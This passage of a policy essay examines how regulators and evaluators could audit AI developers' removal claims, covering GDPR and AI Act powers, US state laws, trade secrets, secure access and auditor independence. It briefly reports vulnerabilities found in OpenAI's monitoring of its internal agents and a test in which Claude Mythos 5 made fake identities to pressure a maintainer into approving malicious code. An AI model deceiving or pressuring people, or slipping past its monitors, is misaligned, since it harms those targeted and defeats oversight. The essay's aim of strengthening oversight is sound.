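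Evaluators also need to return to check that problems have been fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A developer that fails a removal audit will probably also announce a fix after the auditors have left, so the terms of the first audit should provide for a follow-up visit.

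### What European regulators can demand

Data protection authorities can investigate a company without its invitation. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them order the company to provide any information they need for their tasks, carry out data protection audits, and get access to personal data. They can also enter its premises and inspect its equipment, subject to EU and national procedural law. These powers have applied since May 2018. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

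To investigate Ines's complaint, an authority could use these powers to get the request log, the training data and the records of any filtering. It could probably demand access to the weights too, even if it accepted the Hamburg argument that weights aren't personal data, because Article 58 covers all information necessary for its tasks. The power to enter premises is less useful if the servers are in California.

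Article 58 also lets authorities order erasure and restrict or ban processing. Italy's authority used it to restrict ChatGPT in 2023. The UK kept similar powers after leaving the EU, but the ICO's supervision of AI developers has so far led mostly to commitments and revised documents.

The AI Act gives the European Commission separate powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office exercises them. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that developers have to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. This documentation covers where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it, so a developer should already have a description of its filter.

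The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can do this to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The article lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface that lets software send queries to a model. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

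The article doesn't mention weights, fine-tuning or training data. "Further appropriate technical means" could reasonably include an interface for fine-tuning the model, though a developer might argue for a narrower reading. Without that interface, the Commission couldn't run the most informative tests for hidden capabilities. The source code would be a poor substitute, since it describes how the developer trained the model but doesn't contain what the model learned. The Commission could settle the question in the detailed rules it has to adopt for evaluations and for selecting experts.

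The Commission could start using these powers on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later but didn't delay these powers. The Commission's consolidated text from July shows no amendments to Article 92.

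Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (undated) ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. There seems to be no published Article 92 evaluation yet, so nobody outside the Commission knows how much access it will ask for in practice. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives one example of earlier scrutiny, an investigation of X over its Grok tool that the Commission opened in January under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

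The AI Act could apply to a removal claim if the developer relied on the removal to reduce a systemic risk. For example, if a developer told the Commission that its model was safe to release because it had filtered out weapons biology, the Commission could ask for the filter's documentation and test the model. One person's phone number is very unlikely to count as a systemic risk, so Ines would still have to go to a data protection authority. Neither law clearly allows a regulator to make a developer train a comparison model, because both give access to what exists and neither explicitly covers creating another model for the audit.

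### American state laws and government testers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours. Both laws mainly require documents and don't give outside auditors a general right to test a model or search its training data.

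California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A developer could therefore break the law by publicly claiming to have removed bioweapons knowledge when it had done nothing. But the state would need evidence that the claim was false, and it might not receive an incident report until someone had already misused the model.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. If a developer's safety framework relies on a training-data filter, an auditor checking compliance with that framework would have good reason to examine the filter. But if the developer never mentioned filtering, the auditor might have no removal claim to check. None of the three laws is designed for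 privacy complaints like Ines's.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with developers. They focus on dangerous capabilities, so they could help check whether a model had lost its knowledge of weapons or hacking. For a private model, they depend on the developer for access and can't order the developer to hand over training records. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, they can test the model without the developer's agreement.

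### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Their training methods and data sources are valuable to competitors, and an auditor who works for several companies could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. If outside access led to a model's weights being stolen, the risks would be the same as if the developer had published them.

Casper and colleagues quote Google, which argued while lobbying on the AI Act in 2021 that there will always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as auditing inputs and outputs. This is partly right for removal, since source code shows little about what a model has retained. But testing outputs can't reveal a forum page kept on a server or a capability that returns after a little training.

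Confidentiality rules can address much of the concern about trade secrets. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect these secrets, including source code, and data protection authorities have their own secrecy duties. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditors, who see sensitive company information under confidentiality clauses and professional rules. They also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from competitors. This is a good point, although a developer can choose whom it employs.

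On-site testing protects the weights better than sending auditors a copy. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and the auditors work in a secure room. Casper and colleagues compare this with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. In a removal audit, auditors who are on site can also more easily follow a lead from an interview to a particular server. But the developer controls the equipment, so the auditors need a way to check that it has loaded the right model.

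Secure remote access is cheaper. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which auditors could attack, inspect and fine-tune a model through an interface without being able to copy its weights. However, an auditor could reconstruct the weights from the results of some calculations on them, even if the file never left the developer's server. A developer may therefore have good reason to refuse particular requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes. Without one, the developer could refuse any awkward test by calling it a security risk.

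Another option is to give auditors complete access to a mock model and dataset. The auditors use these to write tests, which the developer runs on the real model and dataset. A regulator could use this method to search the training data for Ines's number without reading anyone else's records. But the regulator would have to know that the developer had searched the complete dataset, which is easier if the developer committed to the data cryptographically before training.

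Evaluators have security problems too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March, and in May had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they accessed no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Tests can also affect people outside the laboratory. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's account of a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Both examples are reasons to control testing environments tightly, but neither is a strong reason to leave a removal claim unchecked.

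### Independence and staff

An auditor that depends on the developer for money may hesitate to fail it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

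METR's broader funding should make it less reliant on any one developer. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. But an evaluator that doesn't need a developer's money can still depend on that developer for access. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Some evidence suggests that this hasn't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. One case can't show how other companies would react, or whether METR would be as blunt about a finding that could cost a developer billions.

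Financial auditing offers a partial model. Casper and colleagues note that American law requires auditors to register with a public board, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest, even though their clients pay them. For removal audits, a regulator could choose the auditor, collect the fee from the developer and ban the auditor's staff from taking jobs there for a few years. A legal right of access would help even more, because the developer couldn't punish a critical auditor by refusing it access in future. Experts appointed under Article 92 must be independent of AI developers, but it isn't clear whether accepting free tokens would disqualify them.

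Regulators also need skilled staff. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If a regulator spent that long each year on one question at each of the 11 companies in the ICO's programme, it would need about seven full-time specialists, assuming 45 working weeks a year. That is manageable, although a regulator may struggle to match AI companies' salaries. It would need many more specialists to investigate every erasure complaint in this depth, so it should reserve such audits for a developer's whole removal process.

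Outside experts can fill part of the gap, and the AI Office already receives technical assistance from METR. But EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

Repeatable tests depend on precise claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is losing control of AI. Companies don't yet make standard claims about that risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and methods for measuring it aren't settled. Claims about removal are easier to make precise. Before deciding what access its auditors need, a regulator can ask a developer to state which copies it deleted, which weights it changed, and how much further training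 its model withstood without regaining what was removed.
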